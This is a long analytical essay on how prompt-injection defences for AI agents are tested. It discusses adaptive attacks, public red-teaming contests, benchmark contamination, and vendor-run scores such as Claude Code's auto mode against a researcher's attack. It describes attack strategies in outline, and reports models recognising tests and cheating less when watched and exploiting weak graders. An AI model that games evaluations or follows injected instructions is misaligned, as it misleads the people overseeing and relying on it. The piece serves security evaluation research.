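All the defences so far are meant to recognise malicious text or make the model ignore it. Another kind accepts that the model may be fooled and limits what it can do. For example, a company might use an ordinary program to check every message its email assistant writes and send only those addressed to people the user has named. An injected instruction could still cause the model to write to a thief, but the program would block the email.

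Nasr and colleagues left out some defences that make the agent settle its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Most of their attacks would have been bound to fail against these. They add that such defences suit only some tasks. An agent can't plan everything in advance if the user asks it to read an email and do whatever the email requires.

In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues pointed out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that developers had tested these defences mainly with fixed attacks, the same method that had made the earlier defences look strong. They proposed a protocol in which the attacker knows the rules the outside program enforces. The attacker can try to disguise where text came from, talk the user into approving an action, or leak information through a route the rules don't cover. Testers would record how often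 the attacks succeed, how much useful work the agent still does, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much overhead the checks add.

They first applied the protocol to Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against a list of permissions. Progent has a possible weak point, because a language model writes the list and can extend it during a task. The adaptive attack therefore presented the malicious action as a routine step that already had approval. The agent ran on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the figures are averages of three runs on AgentDojo:

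| | No defence | Progent, ordinary attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent did well, but the adaptive result is weak evidence of how it would fare against a good attacker. On Slack the adaptive attack worked less often than the ordinary one, probably because the polite disguise also made the agent less likely to obey. An attacker who knew both would use whichever worked better in each application, which would raise the average success rate to 4.8%. We can learn nothing about Progent from the office tasks because the attacks failed even without it. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

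Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call the result preliminary. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle. Still, there is good reason to expect outside checks to hold up better, because an attacker has to get a forbidden action past an ordinary program, and persuasive wording doesn't work on a program.

An adaptive attack can also fail because it never starts adapting. *RAISED* (2026) introduces a way of training agents to resist injections and describes an attempt to test it with an adaptive program. Against most of the defended models, the program never had a partial success to build on, so it had no way to improve. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and claims only that the method resists fixed attacks.

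### A standard test with a free attacker

Supporters of shared testing can accept all this evidence because it counts against fixed attacks, not against standard tests. A testing body can standardise everything except the attacks. AgentDojo already allows this by letting researchers supply their own attacks, which is how they exposed weaknesses in MetaSecAlign.

Newer benchmarks include attackers who adapt. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) starts with a fixed injection on a web page and, if it fails, has a program rewrite it based on the agent's reply. The testers define success before they begin. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) lets the attacker change a pop-up and the look of pages they control, but not the user's task, the agent or the defence. The attack program restarts its search for each defence, so the order of testing doesn't put any defence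 at a disadvantage.

Testers can run the same automated attacker against every product, but it finds only the attacks it can write. Jain and colleagues note that attacking models refuse to write some attacks because of their own safety training. Three attacking models together found about twice as many different successful attacks as the best one alone, though they had three times as many chances. Developers can also train their products against an attacker that everyone knows, and Nasr and colleagues warn them not to treat the attacks in their paper as a target.

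### Open competitions

Another way to let attackers adapt is to hold public contests. NIST argues that contests come closer to real attacks because people invent new methods and tailor them to particular targets. Three contests have been especially large.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, with the UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI developers as sponsors. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They made 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules in 44 scenarios, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. Software judged the entries, and participants could appeal its decisions to experts.

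About 3% of the attempts succeeded, and together they made every model misbehave in every way on the list. Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks to form the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark and ran them on 19 models. The models misbehaved in 20% to 60% of cases with one attack per target behaviour, and most came close to 100% with ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini also did badly, although neither had been in the contest.

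*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second contest, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse. An attack usually had to stay hidden to count. For example, if an agent followed a stranger's instruction to mark an urgent email as read, its reply to the user couldn't reveal this. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers made Gemini misbehave at least once in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Claude in 13.

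In the third contest, the defenders adapted as well. For *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), many of them from Microsoft, built a simulated email assistant and told attackers which defences protected it. In the first phase, 292 teams sent 370,724 emails, and fewer than 1% reached the assistant, evaded the defence and triggered the action the attacker wanted. The organisers then strengthened the defences, partly by blocking attacks like those already seen, and invited attackers back for a second phase, in which nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defences protected it at once.

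This is encouraging, but the second phase drew only a quarter as many emails, so the attackers may have tried less. To find out whether the attacks had become weaker, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran attacks from both phases through the same detectors. The original text filter caught 60% of the first phase's attacks and 43% of the second's, which suggests the later attacks were harder to spot. But some other detectors caught more of the later attacks. Because the organisers changed several defences together, they couldn't say which change helped most.

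### Comparing scores when attackers differ

Attackers who can adapt make a test more realistic but its scores harder to compare. Suppose 50 beginners attack Alder's assistant and succeed in 1% of their attempts, while five experts attack Birch's and succeed in 5%. Birch's assistant may still be more secure.

Attackers do differ this much. Jain and colleagues also ran a competition in which entrants wrote attacking programs, all built on the same model, and success rates varied by 23 percentage points between programs. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. Five families of attack worked in several scenarios and on several models with only small changes, and four people wrote every attack in four of those families. If those four had spent the contest on other models, the scores might have been different.

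Prizes also affect how hard attackers try. The second Gray Swan contest offered $40,000, less than a quarter of what the first offered. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the latest version offers $300,000. If attacks succeeded at the same rate in all three contests, the model tested in the latest one would probably be the most resistant.

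The raw number of successes can also mislead. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warned that a large number of successes may be one attack repeated many times. The largest family that Dziemian and colleagues found contained 63 nearly identical attacks.

Comparisons within one round are safer if the organisers plan for them. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the ranking stayed largely stable throughout the contest, but they warn against treating the success rates as measures of security in real use. They also had to leave reasoning on for three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the rest ran without it.

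Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest counting teams instead of attempts, so that one team's thousand failures don't make a defence look strong. In the level where attackers had to steal a profit forecast from GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that attacked the text filter beat it, 32% beat a language model acting as a judge, and 17% beat all the defences combined. Attempt counts are also useful. Across all levels, successful teams failed an average of 89 times before getting past the text filter and 506 times before getting past the judge.

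Organisers could make rounds easier to compare by including the same downloadable model, unchanged, in each one. If attackers broke it in 5% of attempts one year and 10% the next, the second group was probably stronger or had better methods to copy. Organisers could use that difference to adjust the other models' results, but only roughly, because attackers would also learn the repeated model's weaknesses.

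### What a fixed score can still show

Replaying old attacks takes little work and gives every model the same test, and Zou and colleagues turned the best attacks from their contest into a benchmark for this purpose. The difficulty of such a benchmark depends on which models its attacks were developed against. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks which had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks they replayed from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Claude. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks from their own benchmark, the attacks worked 67% of the time on the model they had originally beaten and 12% of the time on others. A model can therefore do well on a fixed set of attacks just because they were developed against a different model.

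A larger and more varied set of attacks is still better than a small one. Fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign on older benchmarks, but 32% succeeded when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from LLMail-Inject.

Like FAR.AI's leaderboard, a fixed set of attacks can at least serve as a floor. Anyone can copy a published attack, so a product that falls for one in testing will also fall for it when a real attacker uses it. The fixed attack on AgentDojo succeeded 30% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence and 28% of the time with Spotlighting. This showed that Spotlighting added almost nothing, and the adaptive attack confirmed it. But against GPT-5 Mini, the same fixed attack never succeeded, either with no defence or with any of seven defences, so a buyer could not have used the results to choose between them. Adaptive attacks then succeeded between 47%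 and 81% of the time, depending on the defence.

Many leading models now score well on the usual robustness tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have reached the top of these tests, and describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find the weaknesses the tests miss.

Withstanding adaptive attackers is better evidence, but it also has limits. Willison (2026) wrote about a public challenge in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed, and said he still wouldn't trust such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate for similar attempts below about one in 2,000, but an attacker with a better method might succeed quickly.

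Premise 1 therefore needs to change. Fixed attacks can set a minimum that products must pass, and testers can repeat them with little effort whenever a product changes. To rank the products that pass, a testing body should fix the tasks, the attacker's access and budget, and the scoring rule. It should then let capable attackers choose their own attacks against all the products in the same round.

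## Systems tuned to the test and what must stay secret

A fixed set of attacks can serve as a minimum standard, but a product may pass because its developer patched only the attacks on the list, because test items leaked into the text its model learned from, or because the model detected the test and behaved differently during it. This is a second objection to premise 1. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: once people have a reason to raise a measure, it tends to stop measuring what it used to.

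### When the test leaks into the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet. If that text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, a model can score well by repeating memorized answers. Researchers call this problem contamination.

A leak probably distorts a security test less than it would an exam, because an attack has no answer to memorise. To benefit, the model would have to learn that the text is an attack, perhaps from a page explaining why a model should refuse it. But a leak can also make the test easier for the model to recognise, for example by teaching it the names of the benchmark's made-up companies.

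Some benchmark makers put a unique string of characters in their files, so that a model which can complete the string has almost certainly seen them. Testers can also compare the published items with new ones of the same kind. A lower score on the new items isn't proof of a leak, because they may simply be harder. Testers therefore need a second model for comparison, one whose training ended before the benchmark came out. Suppose two models resist these shares of the attacks:

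| | Published attacks | New attacks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Newer model | 95% | 75% | 20 points |

The older model can't have seen the published attacks, so its drop suggests that the new ones are slightly harder. The newer model's drop is 15 points larger, probably because it or its developer had seen the published attacks. The two models are equally resistant to the new attacks.

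OpenAI ran a check of this kind on GPT-6 Astra in 2026. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on it, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The old flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra did substantially better on that version too, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Because ExploitBench tests skill at attacking, a leak would have made Astra look more dangerous, whereas a leak in a test of defences would make a model look safer.

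### When developers patch only the list

Blocking published attacks is worth doing, but it can raise the score far more than it improves security. Suppose 10,000 attacks work against an email assistant, and a benchmark uses 100 of them. If the developer blocks only those 100, the assistant's score goes from 0% to 100%, but 99% of the attacks still work. Carmakers did much the same when they strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS was testing.

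Testers can look for this by rewording the listed attacks, or by comparing them with new ones as in the table above. Deliberate patching is harder to tell from an accidental leak, because developers rarely publish the attacks they train against. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded less than 5% of the time on older benchmarks, but 32% of the time when they came from Microsoft's email contest. Narrow patching would produce this pattern, but the contest attacks may just have been better, so the gap doesn't prove that MetaSecAlign's developers trained for the older benchmarks.

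### When the model recognises the test

The software in Volkswagen's diesels used cues such as the position of the steering wheel to detect when a car was being tested in a laboratory, and then ran the emission controls fully. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to American regulators. Researchers noticed the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

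AI researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". One way to measure its effect is to give a model the same task twice and change only whether it has reason to suspect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous writer peralice (2026) tried this with a task that tempts an agent to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

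The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings "very tentative". On a benchmark of similar traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, about 30%. But outside those traps Fable seemed to lie and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus did, so anyone who chooses a model by its score could be misled.

To look for evaluation awareness inside its models, Anthropic has an investigator use tools that read a model's internal activity during a test. A judge model then rates how strongly that activity links awareness of the test to something the model chose to do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found such a link in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives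 little idea of how much the awareness changed Mythos's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers can't correct the test scores without that information.

Other developers' models have the same ability. Forkast reported that the evaluation group Apollo Research found signs of awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

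OpenAI has become more open about the problem. In September, it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. In December, *How we measure alignment* (2026) set out what each of OpenAI's methods can reveal and where it falls short. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), the company says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. The consultancy SEIKOURI adds, in *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, that OpenAI sees more of this in each new generation, so a test that looked real to one model may look staged to the next.

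### Where the Volkswagen comparison fails

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models at OpenAI on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use, whereas Volkswagen's cars always did better in the laboratory.

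The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose made a large difference, and the direction depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. According to SEIKOURI, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test was about respecting warnings and 18% when told that it was about resisting prompt injection. Presumably a model looking for injections mistakes a genuine warning for one and ignores it.

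Evaluation awareness can make a score too low as well as too high, so testers can't assume that the true figure is always worse than the measured one. They have to measure the gap for each model, which Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has started to do.

The comparison also fails because a language model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it to. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected the tests, and a recall could replace it. A language model's developer may not know which cues the model uses, and can't remove the ability by deleting a line of code.

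Attack tests also differ from emissions tests because the cue that reveals the test may be the attack itself, which would be present in real use too. A model that refuses because a message looks like an attack should also refuse a real attacker, so its score is fair. The score misleads when the cue appears only in the test, such as a bank with a placeholder name or an inbox with inconsistent dates. Testers can check for this by comparing results for the same attack in a realistic setting and an obviously artificial one. Most of the evidence so far comes from tests of model behavior without an attacker, so the size of this effect on security scores remains unclear.

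Crash-test-style programmes are particularly vulnerable to systems being tuned to the test, because they use the same procedure every time. A test environment that everyone shares will appear in papers, code and discussions, and later models will learn from them. Organisers could change the names, dates and layout for each round while keeping the tasks and the scoring rule.

Some models also exploit flaws in a test, whether or not they recognise that they are being tested. METR (2026), an evaluation group, caught GPT-5.6 Sol doing this more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. As a result, METR's estimate of the model's abilities depended heavily on how it counted the cheating.

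### Four things that can be public

Leaks and patching are both reasons to keep parts of a test secret. The test can still be public in other ways, because its results, method, test items and attack data can each be published or withheld separately. School exams usually work this way. Anyone can read the syllabus, the marking rules and past papers, but nobody outside the exam board sees this year's questions until the day.

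Crash tests need little secrecy. Carmakers can use a published barrier height to work out which part of the car to strengthen, but it doesn't help anyone hurt a driver. AI tests need more secrecy because criminals can use a working attack, and developers can use it to train for the test.

The b3 benchmark, which Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) present in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, shows how testers divide up their material. It compares the language models at the core of AI agents. The team simulated ten applications, each with three levels of defence, and froze each one at the point where an attack reaches the model. In an online game, 947 people wrote 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The team reran the successful attacks on seven models and chose the 210 strongest. Each of the resulting 30 scenarios uses 21 attacks, five times each, so testing one model takes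 3,150 replies. The model's score, from 0 to 1, is how close those replies came on average to what the attacker wanted.

Bazinska and colleagues published the code, the scenarios and the weaker attacks, but kept back the strongest 210, to limit misuse and to make it harder for developers to train for the test. This is how b3 compares with four other tests:

| | Results | Method | Test items | Attacks |
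|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark | Public, but the draft didn't name the models | Public | Categories described | Only authorised reviewers see the prompts |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Public, with names | Public | Domains and selection rules described | Techniques mostly from public sources |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Public, with names and chart data | Public | Private | Drawn from Gray Swan's contests |
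| Gray Swan's prompt injection contest | Public, with names | Public | Scenarios and judging system public | Small sample public; two government institutes have the full data |
| b3 | Public, with names | Public, with code | Scenarios public | Weaker attacks public; strongest 210 withheld |

All five publish their results and explain their method, so they meet most of what advocates mean by a public procedure. They differ mainly in how much they disclose about their test items and attacks. The Frontier Hazard Tracker had 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models by early December 2026. Its items are private, Gray Swan says, "so they stay out of training data".

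The contest has the most detailed release policy. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, explains that the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation receive all the data and can run the complete benchmark. AI developers receive the attacks on their own models and on downloadable ones, and can use those attacks for training. Gray Swan holds out the rest. The public gets a small sample, plus 95 attacks that beat one downloadable model but none of the commercial ones.

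### What secrecy costs

Under Premise 2, a seller's score isn't enough unless others can repeat the test. If a testing body keeps its attacks secret, others can't repeat its test either, so they have to trust it much as they would have to trust the seller.

That trust may be misplaced even if the testers are honest. Chouldechova and colleagues had the list of requests, so they could object that asking for tips on adult dating apps shouldn't count as harmful. If the list had been secret, models would have kept losing points for answering that request. Outsiders also need the models' replies and their labels to find out how often a grader is wrong, and grading errors can change a score by tens of points.

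Testing can also expose secret items to developers. To test a commercial model, testers usually have to send their attacks to the developer's computers, where the developer may be able to record them. Testers can reduce this risk by using ordinary accounts or getting a promise that nobody will keep the data, but it is safest to assume that a developer knows any attack testers have used on its model. Downloadable models avoid this problem because testers can run them on their own machines.

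Responsible disclosure also reveals test attacks to developers. Security researchers normally warn a company about a flaw before they publish it, so that the company can protect its customers. Bazinska and colleagues offered the affected developers a chance to patch their models before the release of the data. This was good for customers, but a developer that patched its model against only those attacks would look better on any later test that used them.

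### Keeping a secret test honest

Testers can replace the items regularly. Dziemian says Gray Swan plans to update its contest benchmark every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. New items limit the damage from leaks and narrow patching, and testers can publish the old ones for outsiders to inspect once developers have fixed the flaws. But producing a new set every quarter would take a lot of people, since only about one attack in a thousand was good enough to use for b3. Scores from different quarters would also be hard to compare unless the organisers included an unchanged model each time.

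Another option is to give the secrets to trusted custodians. The British and American institutes can rerun Gray Swan's benchmark and look for bad items or a biased grader without exposing the attacks. But the public benefits only if the institutes run these checks and publish what they find.

OpenAI is trying a version of this for its internal tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the research group Transluce, describes a six-week arrangement in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices, examine its private tests of how models behave, and report to the public. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists three other groups taking part, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, and says the programme also covers safeguards and monitoring. The programme's rules deal with secure access, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Such visits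 let outsiders see material that would never be safe to post online, though the developer has to agree to the terms.

A third approach is to publish a sample of the attacks and hide the rest. If the sample is random, comparing a product's results on the two sets can reveal tuning. Suppose testers have 1,000 independent attacks and publish 200 at random. A year later, a product falls for 2% of the published attacks and 12% of the hidden ones. Chance alone would produce a gap above five points less than 5% of the time, and this gap is ten points, so the developer has probably trained on the sample.

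Both b3 and Gray Swan's contest withhold their most dangerous attacks, so the attacks they publish aren't a random sample. On average, b3's public attacks score 0.18 and its hidden ones 0.56, so a typical model will look much worse on the hidden attacks even if it wasn't tuned to the public ones. Testers can still compare the gap across models. If one model scored 0.02 on the public attacks and 0.56 on the hidden ones, there would be reason to suspect tuning. But outsiders who have only the weaker attacks can't reliably reproduce the ranking, since Bazinska and colleagues found that the quality of the attacks affected it more than any other choice they examined.

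Withholding attacks from some developers but not others also makes the hidden part of the benchmark least informative about the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic receives the attacks that beat Claude, but Google doesn't. These attacks often work on other models, so they are a hard test for Gemini. The attacks withheld from Anthropic are mostly ones that beat weaker models, and they rarely work on Claude, so testing it properly requires new attacks.

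A testing body could combine these approaches by publishing its results, method and retired attacks, letting custodians rerun the current attacks, and replacing those every few months. This would deal with most leaks and narrow patching. It would do much less about evaluation awareness, because a model sees the items when it takes the test, even if the testers have hidden them from its developer. Testers need realistic settings to address that and, as with the diesels, measurements from ordinary use.

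## Tests run by vendors and the need for replication

According to premise 2, a seller's own score can't show how well a defence resists attackers unless others can repeat the test. To judge that, we need to know who runs the tests that companies quote and what repeating one would involve.

### Who runs the test

Developers test their own products and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, according to the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. These documents vary in what they disclose. VentureBeat found that Google's document for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute success rates, and that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.2 didn't show how the rates changed with repeated attempts.

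In a commissioned test, an outside firm does the work, but the developer picks the firm, pays it and often decides whether to publish. A company that sells defences benefits when other companies' models do badly in its tests, because a bad score gives customers a reason to buy a filter. Independent testers don't sell anything that depends on the result, though a successful attack gets them more attention than a failed one.

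An honest company can still mislead people by choosing which results to publish. Suppose attacks succeed against an assistant 5% of the time. In a test of 50 independent attempts, there is about an 8% chance that none succeed. If the company runs ten such tests, there is a 55% chance that at least one will have no successful attacks, and the company can truthfully advertise that one. Paying outsiders to run all ten wouldn't change the odds. The company could solve the problem by announcing each test in advance and publishing every result.

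### Two ways to repeat a test

People can check a score by rerunning the test with the same attacks and grader, or by testing the same claim with fresh attacks. A rerun can expose mistakes, lucky results and unreported settings, but it can't show that the attacks were too weak. Rerunning Birch's old attacks on its email assistant would show that the assistant still blocks 99% of them, while fresh attacks could show that it is easy to break.

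Some public tests are easy to rerun. UK AISI's *CodeIPI* puts a coding agent in a sealed environment with no network connection and plants fake secrets there. The version published in April 2026 had 35 tasks with injected instructions and ten harmless ones. Its report has a version number and lists the models that have only summary results. But the test is small. By the rule of three, an agent that resisted all 35 injections could still follow about 9% of similar ones.

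### The commissioned test of Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user's permission before acting. In auto mode, a classifier makes most permission decisions instead of the user, and blocks actions that look destructive or that the user didn't ask for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most subscriptions would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users had been approving 97% of permission requests, which suggested that many were approving requests without reading them.

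Anthropic hired a firm called Trajectory Labs to test the agent against prompt injection. The firm used 72 scenarios that it kept from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have done the user irreversible harm, for example by leaking private data. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

| | Automatic review on | Permission checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
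| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The test had some strengths. Anthropic had never seen the scenarios, so it couldn't have patched its models against them. Trajectory had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, which if anything should have made them more effective against Claude than against GPT. GPT also ran at its maximum reasoning effort, while the Claude models ran at a lower setting. But Anthropic noted that OpenAI had since updated its automatic review, which could change the result.

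The lead over OpenAI may also be less certain than 720 attempts suggest. A 5.83% success rate means 42 successes, which could have come from as few as five scenarios. If the two products were equally resistant and their results differed in only five scenarios, all five would favour the same product by chance one time in 16. Publishing the results for each scenario would show whether the successes were spread more widely.

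The test also shows very little about what auto mode adds. With permission checks off, attacks succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time across three models, or twice in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had only two attacks left to stop. To measure auto mode's effect, Trajectory would have needed attacks that often worked on the newer Claude models.

### What zero successes in 720 attempts can show

If the 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the highest plausible success rate at 3/720, or about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are unlikely to be independent. If Claude recognises an attack the first time, it will probably recognise it the other nine times. In the extreme case, where all ten runs always agree, the test has produced only 72 independent results, and the limit rises to about 4%.

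Statisticians handle the cases in between by calculating an effective number of attempts, where *r* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario:

effective attempts = 720 / (1 + 9*r*)

| Correlation between runs | Effective attempts | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 (always agree) | 72 | 4% |

When every run fails, the results contain no information about *r*, so the cautious choice is 4%.

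Even that limit applies only to attacks like Trajectory's 72 scenarios. Extending it to real attacks would require a random sample of everything attackers might try, and nobody has a list to sample from. Trajectory's attacks were also a fixed set, developed against an older model and not revised to get past auto mode.

### Rehberger's attack

Twelve days after auto mode became the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who blogs as wunderwuzzi, reported a targeted attack in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). The attack made Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, execute an attacker's program when the user had asked it only to summarize a website. It worked 60–80% of the time on a small sample.

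Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main version of the attack worked in three out of five runs, and that two configurations of a second version worked in three out of five and four out of five. Five runs are too few to measure the success rate well, since three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But they are enough to show that this attack works far more often than 4% of the time, because at a 4% rate, three or more successes in five runs would happen only about once in 1,700 times.

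Both results can be correct. Suppose one in every 1,000 possible attacks works as well as Rehberger's. Someone who picked 72 attacks at random would have a 93% chance of missing all of them, but an attacker who found one could use it repeatedly.

Rehberger tested the broader claim that a customer might take from Trajectory's test, that auto mode protects people who send Claude Code to an untrusted website. He did not rerun the test's 72 scenarios. A rerun would probably have found few or no successes and left the weakness hidden.

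One defence of Anthropic's figure is that the two tests measured different things. Willison (2026) agreed with a reader who pointed out that Rehberger's attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions that the attacker had planted. So the attack doesn't refute a claim about prompt injection in the strict sense. The user still suffers the same harm. A benchmark has to define which attacks it covers, but attackers can use others.

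Rehberger also saw a failure that Trajectory's success rate could not measure. In a few runs, Claude noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a vulnerability to fix. According to Crosley, Anthropic's position was that auto mode is a convenience with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee, and that real protection comes from isolating the agent and restricting its network access. Crosley considers this the honest answer and thinks Anthropic should never have marketed the 0.00% figure as a property of the product. Rehberger thinks Anthropic sent mixed messages with the figure and the reply.

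Anthropic's announcement warned that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". But Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying publicly, shortly before the launch, "we've pretty much mitigated every attack".

The announcement also included less flattering results. In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and in each session the organisers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands and let 116 through. In another test, Apollo Research wrote attacks on the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

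Someone could therefore cite the same document to put auto mode's failure rate at 0%, 7% or 11%. Trajectory counted attacks that got past every layer of defence, including the model's own training, while the other two tests counted dangerous actions that got past the classifier. All three figures are useful, but a customer who heard only the 0% figure would expect too much of auto mode.

### A score that rose by 54 points in a month

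Companies that sell AI defences also publish rankings. F5, a network security company, rates AI models every month on its Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI), where a higher score means a more secure model. F5 Labs' *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* describes a second score, for which autonomous agents attack a whole system and try to extract information from it. F5 sells filters for AI models and an automated red-teaming service, and says the red teaming informs both scores. A low score for a popular model is good advertising for a filter, even though CASI ranks only models.

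Between July and August 2026, several models' scores rose sharply. The July figures come from F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026), and the August ones from F5 Labs (2026):

| | July | August | Share of the gap to 100 that closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.08 | 97.62 | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.54 | 97.40 | 65% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.58 | 74.65 | 53% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16.25 | 70.28 | 65% |

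F5's August report doesn't explain the rise or mention that Grok 4.3 had scored 16.25 a month earlier. Grok's developer, xAI, runs the model on its own computers, so it could have strengthened it. But GLM-5.2 is downloadable, and downloaded copies don't improve by themselves. The last column also shows that Grok and the two Claude models each closed about 65% of the gap between their July score and 100, though they had started from very different scores. Two developers working separately are unlikely to have produced such similar improvements.

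The most likely explanation is that F5 changed its attacks, its settings or the way it calculates the score. F5 Labs' *Introducing the CASI Leaderboards* mentions an attack library that gains more than 10,000 prompts a month, so the test may be slightly different each time. But adding prompts alone probably wouldn't raise every score, because new attacks tend to be harder to resist than old ones. When F5 added a new type of attack in July, the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 both fell slightly.

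The change affects comparisons between models. In August F5 gave xAI's new Grok 4.5 a score of 45.20, the lowest on its list, and contrasted it with 70.28 for Grok 4.3. The new model looks much weaker than the old one in that comparison, but it would look much stronger against Grok 4.3's July score of 16.25. F5 also wrote that security gaps between open and closed models had stayed static, but the gap between Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2 on its own index had fallen from 46.5 points to 23.

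The four models in the table stayed in the same order, so the index may still work as a rough ranking. But its scores are hard to interpret, even though F5 doesn't make Grok or GLM. To find out what happened, outsiders would need the prompts and settings for both months and the scoring formula. Premise 2 should therefore apply to everyone who publishes a score, not only to sellers scoring their own products.

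### Whose product is in the ranking

Lakera, which sells a filter called Lakera Guard, has produced two benchmarks. Its researchers led the work on b3, which ranks the language models inside agents and doesn't include the company's filter. The other, PINT, ranks filters that detect prompt injection, and Lakera has listed its own filter first. The company keeps PINT's test items secret so that nobody can train on them, and says it doesn't train Lakera Guard on them either, but competitors can't check this. They could accept the ranking more easily if someone else held the items.

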